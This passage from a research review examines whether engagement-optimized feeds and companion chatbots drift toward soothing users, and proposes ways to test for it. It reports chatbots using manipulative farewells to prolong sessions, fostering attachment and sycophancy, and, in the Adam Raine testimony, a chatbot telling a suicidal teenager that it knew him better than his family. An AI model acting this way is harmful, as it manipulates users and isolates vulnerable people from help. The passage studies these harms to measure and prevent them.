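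People left almost at once after the calm farewell. Comfort may still keep people talking earlier in the conversation or bring them back the next day. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using an app. A company that measures minutes per session might therefore favour manipulative farewells, while one that measures return visits might do better with a chatbot that comforts people and then lets them leave.

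The farewell tactics also have a limited reach, because users often leave without saying goodbye. They said it in only 11.5% of the real conversations studied on Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, though more often in long conversations. The audit also can't show where the tactics came from. Chai Research has described training its chatbots on engagement, yet Chai's rate of 13.5% was the lowest among the five apps that used the tactics. Some companies may have asked for this behaviour, and some models may have learned it from romantic fiction.

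### Choosing a chatbot over a person

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often receive comfort from a chatbot without looking for it. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied warmth and accuracy.) For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, and gets a sympathetic answer. A good experience then makes people more likely to choose a chatbot next time. About a quarter of people in a national US survey said they had turned to AI for emotional support, which makes up roughly 3% of interactions with general-purpose chatbots.

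The main evidence comes from the 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, so it isn't independent of the results above. Participants said at the beginning and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Daily conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Any topic | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal topics | little change | little change |

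The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift, and it can't be explained just by people who already preferred AI choosing to confide in it. The shift occurred even though the chatbot had no instructions to act as a companion and participants talked to it for only five minutes a day.

However, the shift was in a stated preference, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on it. Participants who spent a month discussing their lives with ChatGPT learned how good it was at such conversations, while those who discussed other things did not. If most had expected it to be useless, a more favourable view afterwards could be a correction rather than a loss. Someone might now be happy to tell a chatbot about a bad day and still see friends as often as before.

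Some evidence also suggests that such effects fade. The people in Suh and colleagues' study had earlier taken part in a five-week experiment in which some used a chatbot daily for emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles. A year later, those users did not differ reliably from the other participants in social connectedness, loneliness or their motives for using AI. The groups were small enough to hide a modest difference, but if a few weeks of comfort reliably started people withdrawing from others, some sign of it might have remained.

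Guingrich and Graziano directly tested for effects on people's social lives by comparing Replika users with people who played word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company, but this difference had gone by the end of the third week. Talking to Replika may have reminded people of their need for company, since satisfying that need should have weakened the wish.

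Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. This is a correlation between users' opinions, and their social health scores showed no such link.

### People who already use companion apps

Trials that recruit the general public may miss harm to people who seek out companion chatbots. Researchers have also studied those people, but they can't assign anyone to be lonely and seek out a chatbot, so the results are correlations.

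*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it more intensively reported higher well-being. But among people who used it equally intensively, those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the others, and the gap was wider among heavier users. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it for companionship, but the study found no sign that this made up for having fewer.

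A chatbot might be harming these people, or unhappy people might be more likely to want its company. The researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations because they surveyed people only once. Their measure of well-being also included loneliness and social support, so people with few friends would tend to score lower on it whatever they did online.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users for a year before and after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They compared these with posts by similar people who used ChatGPT or its rivals, used voice assistants such as Alexa, or did not mention using AI. Expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more in the Replika users' posts than in those of any comparison group, by an estimated 0.44% to 0.58% for loneliness and 0.61% to 1.39%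 for suicidal thoughts.

Comparing changes over time controls for stable differences between people, such as a lasting tendency to be lonely, but not for a crisis that led someone to Replika. If a man loses his partner in March, installs the app in April and writes about loneliness all summer, his grief may look like an effect of Replika. People can also start posting in a forum long after they start using the app, and they may write more openly about loneliness once they have found a forum where others do.

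Replika's own decisions could also have contributed to the distress. In early 2023, the company removed erotic roleplay from the app. De Freitas's review describes how users grieved the change and how their posts showed poorer mental health afterwards. If the removal fell within the year after many users' first posts, some of the distress may have come from losing the comfort rather than from receiving it.

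Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 volunteers who used companion apps, most of them recruited from fan forums. The users described relief at being able to talk at any hour without being judged, and some also described relying on the chatbot too much and withdrawing from other people. The interviews show that both can happen to the same person, but the sample is too small and selective to estimate how often.

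Withdrawal from other people is worth taking seriously even if it is rare, because the worst cases are so severe. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, the chatbot told him that his brother knew only the version of him that he let others see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. Such a message is comforting, but it also gives a person in danger a reason not to turn to his family.

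There is less evidence on whether comfort replaces action. Quan and colleagues cite 2026 research in *Science* in which sycophantic chatbots made people less inclined to act considerately toward others and more dependent on the chatbot. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a pleasant reply can make people less willing to put something right, though the chatbots in that research agreed with people, which is different from calming them.

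### When nobody else would have answered

Many conversations with a chatbot don't replace a conversation with a person. Shi and colleagues point out that people often need support late at night, during working hours or just after a quarrel with the person they would normally talk to. Others hold back from asking for support because they fear being judged or becoming a burden. Nine of PAIR's 19 users valued being able to talk without having to give much in return. For someone who would otherwise lie awake alone, even a few minutes of relief is a clear benefit.

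The overall benefit of comfort from a chatbot depends on how often the chatbot replaces a person. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot reduces someone's loneliness by 2 points for an evening, and a friend would reduce it by 3. Each chatbot conversation gains the user 2 points if they would otherwise have talked to no one, but loses them 1 point if they would otherwise have called the friend. The user benefits overall if more than a third of the conversations are of the first kind. This calculation leaves out what the friend gets from the call and whether the friendship will last if the two talk less often.

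In one survey in De Freitas's review, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, and a survey of current users leaves out anyone the app failed to help. Still, if even a fraction of these users are right, the benefit is large, and a rule that made chatbots colder with everyone might take it away.

The review also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. This is the opposite of displacement, but the control group received nothing, so any regular, friendly activity might have had the same effect.

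Zhang and colleagues found that using Character.AI for companionship did not appear to make up for having few friends, which seems to count against this more hopeful view. But people who turn to a companion chatbot when they are loneliest would look worse off in a survey even if it was helping them. To settle this, researchers would have to offer companion chatbots to some isolated people and equally regular human contact or activities to others, and follow both groups for much longer than three or four weeks.

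The behavior of PAIR's users suggests that people can, to some extent, judge for themselves what to confide in a chatbot. Some told it private things that they would have hesitated to tell anyone else and might otherwise have told no one. Others talked to it about ordinary events and took their more serious worries to people.

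## How to test for a drift toward soothing

Quan and colleagues could report how PAIR affected arousal because their participants rated their mood before and after every conversation. Feeds and chatbots don't normally collect such ratings, and without them researchers can't tell whether a system has learned to soothe people or whether its users have become more tense.

### Drift as a number

To measure a drift toward soothing, researchers need a calm score for what a system shows or writes, a record of how people feel on arrival, and a second system that draws on the same content but isn't optimized for use. If C(m, *t*) is the average calm score of what people in mood *m* receive in month *t*, then

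drift(m) = [C_use(m, *t*) − C_use(m, 0)] − [C_control(m, *t*) − C_control(m, 0)]

Suppose calm videos make up 30% of what tense visitors see in both versions of an app in January. By June, the share is 45% in the version trained on viewing time and 36% in the version that picks videos at random. The random version's picks don't depend on anyone's behaviour, so its 6-point rise must come from new uploads. Subtracting that from the trained version's 15-point rise leaves a drift of 9 percentage points. Comparing tense visitors only with other tense visitors also removes the effect of a stressful spring bringing in more of them.

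A feed might itself make people tenser, so researchers should also randomly assign people to one of two versions, keep them on it for months and compare how they feel when they open the feed. If one group becomes tenser at that point than the other, the difference between the versions caused it. Both versions should start untrained, because a trained feed may already show mostly calm videos when the test begins.

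The calm score could come from a separate experiment. Researchers would show a video to tense people, measure how much their tension fell, and subtract the drop among similar people who watched something neutral. This scores the video by its effect rather than by content such as rain. But the method is too slow for millions of videos, or for a chatbot that writes new replies each time. Researchers will be tempted to have software estimate people's feelings from what they write instead.

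### What text reveals about arousal

In PAIR, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each participant's account of an event and estimated how the participant felt. Its valence estimates correlated at 0.681 with participants' own ratings, but its arousal estimates correlated at only 0.236. A second set of estimates, made after the conversation, correlated slightly less for arousal (0.175).

A weak correlation makes a study more expensive. Suppose a text estimate equals a person's true arousal plus random error, and the error is unrelated to the true value or to which system the person used. The average difference between two groups then stays the same, but individual scores are more spread out, by a factor of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the estimate and the truth. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false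 alarm, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / (*d*² × *r*²)

people. The estimate therefore multiplies the required sample by 1/*r*². For a small difference (*d* = 0.2), the numbers are as follows.

| Measure | *r* | 1/*r*² | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, treated as exact | 1 | 1 | 390 |
| Valence from text, before the conversation | 0.681 | 2.2 | 850 |
| Arousal from text, before the conversation | 0.236 | 18 | 7,000 |
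| Arousal from text, after the conversation | 0.175 | 33 | 12,800 |

These figures are rough because people's own ratings contain errors too, and PAIR's correlations pool many sessions from the same 19 participants. Testing for drift also requires estimating changes in arousal, which may be harder than estimating its level.

A large company could afford to recruit 12,800 people, but a bigger sample wouldn't correct a systematic error. On average, the model's arousal estimates were 0.129 points too low before the conversation and 1.097 points too low afterwards. Participants' own ratings rose by 0.334 points, so the model's estimates would have fallen by about 0.63. Anyone relying on the estimates would have concluded that PAIR calmed people, when on average people reported feeling slightly more activated.

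The model may have counted a conversation as effective just because it sounded comforting. This error could make a drift appear where there was none. It would cancel out in the drift formula if it were equal in both groups, but it might be larger in the group whose chatbot had merely learned to sound more soothing.

Venting can look like anger in writing. A participant quoted in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which appears to be a longer account of the same study, explains that people sometimes aren't very upset and "just want to talk about it."

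Researchers can improve text estimates by giving the model examples from the same person. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimated mood from essays and lists of feeling words by American service workers. Its correlation of 0.554 for arousal was the best among 25 teams and would reduce the multiplier from 18 to about 3. Most of its success came from people whose earlier ratings it had been given. Earlier ratings were also more useful than the text for forecasting how someone's mood would change next. Both results suggest that a few direct questions are more useful than a large archive of messages.

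Adding voice recordings may not help. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on outside observers' ratings of emotion. On one set of recorded monologues, a voice model agreed fairly well with observers about arousal (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with the speakers' own ratings (0.03). A panel of listeners could therefore agree that a chatbot's users sounded calm while the users still felt tense.

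### Asking people and measuring their bodies

Testing for sedation as defined requires separate measures of tension and energy, which two short questions would provide. A single question about arousal is ambiguous because "arousal" can mean either one. In *egoEMOTION* (2025), a dataset of physiological recordings and self-reported feelings, higher arousal went with a much weaker sense of control, as it would if people took "arousal" to mean tension. In PAIR, average arousal and sense of control both rose, which fits energy better.

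Self-reports have problems too. Asking people about their state can interrupt it, and someone who knows a study is about relaxation may report feeling relaxed. People who have fallen asleep don't answer. Researchers can check for the first problem by questioning only a random part of each group and comparing their app use with that of the others.

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, which happens in both fear and excitement, so it can show that someone is activated but not whether the feeling is pleasant. It also responds to heat and movement. Heart rate is easier to collect because many people already wear a watch that records it, but it changes with posture, caffeine and exercise. It can also slow when someone pays close attention to a screen, so a falling heart rate might mean that a viewer is calm, drowsy or absorbed in what they are watching.

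Neither signal can replace the two questions. The signals are most useful for checking people's answers, particularly during use, when asking would be disruptive. If people say that a feed of rain videos relaxes them, but their skin conductance falls no further than it does when they sit quietly, they may be describing the effect they expect the videos to have.

### Tests for feeds

The simplest control for a feed is a random selection from the same videos, but people may leave quickly because the videos are irrelevant to them. Researchers could add a control that selects videos on people's favourite subjects without using data on how long they watch. A chronological feed is easier to obtain, but it usually shows only accounts that a person follows, so it may contain different material.

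*WatchLens* (2026) describes a platform on which outside researchers can run such experiments. In one study, participants chose from a pool of 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. The home feed always picked evenly from the categories, and only the rule for choosing what came next varied. Each participant tried the different rules, and two groups tried them in different orders. When the system suggested similar videos, people watched more by all four measures, with the largest increase in total watch time per session. With added questions about tension and energy, and more videos of potters and train journeys in the pool, the same design could show whether similar videos hold people by soothing them, though it couldn't show what TikTok's own system has learned.

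Outsiders can test for this drift with scripted accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a procedure they can use. The researchers gave each account a history of interest in a topic, waited a day for TikTok to respond, and then recorded its "For You" recommendations for 15 days. The accounts skipped unwanted videos after one or two seconds, because an instant skip might look artificial and a longer pause might register as interest.

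An audit would need one group of accounts that lingers on calm videos and another that lingers equally long on rousing ones. A third group could linger on something with no emotional meaning, such as videos with mostly blue thumbnails, to show how strongly the feed repeats any preference. Researchers should run some accounts in the morning and others late at night. The most informative result would be if ten minutes of lingering on calm videos changed the feed more than ten minutes on rousing ones, across unrelated subjects. That would suggest the system had learned something about calm itself.

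The accounts in *AutoLike* (2025) follow a reward function instead of a fixed script, so they can learn which actions bring up a chosen kind of content. Researchers could use them to find the fewest actions needed to fill a feed with rain videos. This would show what the recommender can do, but ordinary viewers might never take those actions, and automated accounts can't show how the videos make people feel.

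Scoring the videos is harder than collecting them. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found some movement toward more positive videos as accounts followed recommendations from political topics. But it sorted videos into joy, sadness, anger, fear and neutral, so a peaceful video could count as either joyful or neutral. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) had to score short videos by their titles and descriptions, because most had music and no speech. The image model that Gebhardt and colleagues built for editing pictures could help, since it needs no words. Its arousal estimates were off by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it doesn't process sound, and a still frame can't show how fast a video moves.

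The best test, which only a company can run, is to train identical copies of its ranker on different targets. One copy would learn from shares, another from minutes watched, and a third from whether people came back the next day. A fourth would learn from something other than use, such as whether people said the next morning that their viewing had been worth the time. The company would assign users to the copies at random and train each copy only on data from its own group. If tense visitors stay longer with calm videos but rarely share them, the copy trained on minutes should come to recommend more calm videos than the copy trained on shares. The effect of training on return visits is harder to predict, because calm viewing might leave people rested and content to stay away.

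Each group would then answer the tension and energy questions before watching, during the session and an hour after it. The first answers identify who arrived tense, and the second show whether the feed soothed them. If tension falls during viewing and returns within the hour while energy stays low, the results match Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's findings about television. Tense people usually become less tense anyway, but this affects every group, so comparing the groups cancels it out.

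In PAIR, changes in arousal had a standard deviation of 1.393 points on a nine-point scale. If a trial had similar variation and one session per person, it would need about 760 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 points, or about 120 in each group to detect a difference of 0.5 points.

### Tests for chatbots

A chatbot test can start with scripted users whose problems require action. One is anxious about a bill due on Friday. Another is bored and has been putting off a course application. A third is furious that a landlord kept their deposit, and has a deadline to object. Each needs a matched version who has nothing left to do, such as someone whose terrible shift is over. Comfort is enough for these matched users, so a chatbot that assigns tasks to everyone shouldn't get full marks.

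A second language model can play these users. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) describes simulated clients whose explicit levels of valence and arousal affect how they write. A client in a highly activated, unpleasant state sends more urgent or fragmented messages. This would let researchers vary a user's agitation while keeping the facts of the bill the same.

Judges should give each conversation separate scores for calming language, accuracy, a workable next step, and referral to other people where that would help. If these were combined into one score, a soothing manner could make up for a missed deadline. Judges should also score the whole conversation rather than individual replies, because someone who is panicking may need a minute of comfort before any advice is useful.

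*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why separate scores matter. Its simulated users have one score for emotional improvement and another for cognitive growth, roughly progress in thinking about the problem.

| Chatbot | Emotional improvement | Cognitive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.12 | 56.69 |
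| Trained with an emotion-based reward (RLVER) | 73.95 | 59.81 |
| Trained with both rewards (NeMo) | 88.86 | 69.31 |

The model trained on emotion alone gained about 13 points in emotional improvement but only 3 in cognitive growth. Averaging the two scores would have hidden most of that imbalance. The comparison favours NeMo because it was trained and tested on the same kind of simulated user. Neither score measures what a real person would do.

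The simulator also makes the questionable assumption that listless users need soothing. Its users are most open to guidance at moderate arousal, and it gives emotional support more weight as arousal becomes either very high or very low. Zillmann's theory predicts that listless people would want stimulation instead. A chatbot trained on these simulated users could learn to soothe people who are already too subdued.

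In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether chatbots encourage people to become attached to them. A language model played four characters, including a student and a recently widowed man. In some conversations, the character treated the chatbot as increasingly human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In matched control conversations, the character did none of these. The test covered eight models and 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. When the character did all three, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control conversations.

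That result came from one judge, a Claude model. A second judge, GPT-5.2, found a significant increase in only four models. The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically, but they reached different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between a single kind of pressure and its control. The Claude judge gave 52.4% of replies the lowest score, which means the reply maintained boundaries, while GPT-5.2 gave it to 8.9%. Drift is a difference between scores, so whether it appears can depend on how a judge uses the bottom of the scale.

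Of the seven behaviours that Singh and colleagues scored, joining in repeated requests for reassurance is the closest to soothing. It was among the behaviours the judges agreed on least, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for individual replies. A test of calming would therefore need people to check the software's scores, ideally people who are themselves worried about a bill.

Researchers should repeat the same conversations with each new version of a chatbot. They should use the same judge and include an old model each time, so that a change in the judge doesn't look like a change in the chatbot. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, also recommends rerunning scenarios after updates. Anthropic made a similar comparison for sycophancy and found it half as often in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when users asked for relationship guidance.

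Finding that a newer version of a chatbot soothes people more than an older one doesn't show why. The developer might have deliberately instructed it to calm people. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a rule that voice assistants should de-escalate when a speaker is upset and highly activated. To attribute the increase to optimization for use, researchers need two models that differ only in whether training rewarded use. They could train such a pair from an open model.

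Scripted users have no tension to relieve, so the last stage needs real people with tasks to do. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of the two models, ask how tense and energetic they feel before the conversation and an hour after it, and check within a week whether they had done the task, such as paying a bill or sending an application.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Existing evaluations of dependence and well-being cover parts of the drift toward soothing, but they rarely address arousal. *INTIMA* (2025) codes whether replies try to keep the user engaged, present the chatbot as better than human company, or direct the user to another person. The last code could serve directly as the referral score. The codes describe what a chatbot writes, so they can't show whether the user became calmer or did anything afterwards.

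*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) follows simulated users through long conversations in which more bad news arrives, such as a comparison with more successful relatives. It places each user's emotion on a single scale from negative to positive and rewards chatbots that keep it high. A pleasantly drowsy user could score as well as one who is happy and ready to act.

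*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 28 chatbots, comes closest to testing for sedation. Its checklist includes soothing distress, matching a user's energy and not dampening good news. But judges use the checklist to reach ten broader scores and don't report the items separately. It found that chatbots most often failed by offering warmth in place of real support.

The simulated users in that evaluation confide more when a chatbot earns their trust and withdraw when it judges, lectures or rushes them. In one example, a woman is afraid of getting married. She withdraws when the chatbot tells her the fear is normal and asks whether she has talked to her fiancé, and opens up when it recognizes that she fears losing control of her life. This matters to anyone who wants to reward chatbots for suggesting next steps, because a suggestion that comes too early can end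 the conversation.

Developers' tests concentrate on serious harm. For a 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance that compared the new version with the previous one. Another language model checked whether replies broke OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence. A reply that tells someone not to worry about a bill could easily pass that check. In August 2026, OpenAI added tests for users under 18 and explained that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for most use. A test for calming should also use those settings, since people seeking comfort will probably use the default.

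Anthropic has described evaluations of Claude's sycophancy and of how it handles suicide and self-harm. A 2025 study by the company comes closer to measuring mood. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), people who discussed emotional matters with Claude tended to become more positive as the conversation went on, which is a change in valence rather than arousal.

Some researchers do account for arousal. Bo and colleagues simulate it, and *EmoTrace* (2026) uses human labels of valence and arousal for each message from someone seeking support. A chatbot's internal emotion vectors might offer another measure. But Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found that in six Gemma models these vectors matched human ratings of arousal (0.36 to 0.67) less well than ratings of valence (0.71 to 0.78).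 Only PAIR had real users rate their own arousal, but it had no control group and didn't compare versions, so it can't detect drift. None of these evaluations had people report how tense and how energetic they felt an hour after they stopped chatting.

### What each result would mean

Each entry in this table compares tense people using the system trained on use with equally tense people using the control.

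| Interpretation | Calm output over time | Tension when use ends | Energy an hour later | Problem dealt with within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rises more | Lower | Same or higher | As often or more often |
| Sedation | Rises more | Lower | Lower, or the same if action falls | Less often, or the same if energy falls |
| User demand only | Rises equally, because people request it | Same | Same | Same |
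| No effect on feelings | Rises more | Same | Same | Same |

The first two rows and the last would all show a drift in output, but only sedation leaves people less energetic or less inclined to act. In the last row, the system has learned what tense people watch or read without making them less tense. To identify user demand, researchers have to let people make searches and requests in both versions and record them. If neither output nor feelings differ between versions and people request no more calming content than before, there is nothing to explain.

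Researchers must decide in advance what counts as the same level of energy. A trial with 60 people might find no significant difference because it was too small. Researchers could specify, for example, that differences under 0.2 points don't matter, and conclude that energy is the same only if the whole margin of error lies within that range.

### Testing without the company

Outsiders can already do much of this. They can run scripted accounts, build their own feeds, pay volunteers to answer questions about mood, and send the same messages to every public version of a chatbot. They should save the replies, because companies retire old models. They can't retrain TikTok's ranker or see every video it might have chosen, so they can't fully separate the effect of optimization from the effect of a change in the supply of videos.

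Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Researchers could ask volunteers to switch to it for randomly chosen weeks and report their tension and energy throughout the study. The control is imperfect because this feed may show different videos, such as whatever is popular nearby, and may still favour videos that get a lot of use.

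Article 40 lets researchers apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, which can include harm to people's mental well-being. Detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025 list examples of such data, including records of what individuals saw and the results of companies' tests of new features. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

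Past product tests could be especially valuable. If a platform has already compared rankers trained on different targets, researchers could rate the calmness of what each group saw without asking the company to run a new test. The logs wouldn't record users' moods, so researchers would also need volunteers who report their feelings and agree to have their answers linked to their records. Article 40 applies to a chatbot developer only if the Commission has designated its service as a very large platform or search engine.

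### Audits over months

Shi and colleagues, who studied emotional dependence on chatbots, argue that regulators should look at how people change over months of use. They criticize a California law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, for focusing on harm within individual conversations and on products designed for companionship. They want major AI companies to commission and publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with rising loneliness and less contact with other people.

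A correlation between heavy use and loneliness wouldn't show which came first. An audit would be more informative if it randomly assigned willing users to the current chatbot or to a version trained without rewards for use, then followed both groups. Questioning users for one week each month could be enough to track how tense they are when they start a chat, how energetic they are an hour after it ends, and whether they are dealing with their problems. Auditors would also have to find out why people dropped out, since those who felt worst might be the first to stop answering.

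Shi and colleagues also propose that companies stop tying emotional support to measures such as time spent, messages and return visits. If regulators required this in one country before another, researchers could compare how chatbots changed in each. They would need to start asking people about tension and energy before the rule took effect, because they couldn't collect those answers afterwards.
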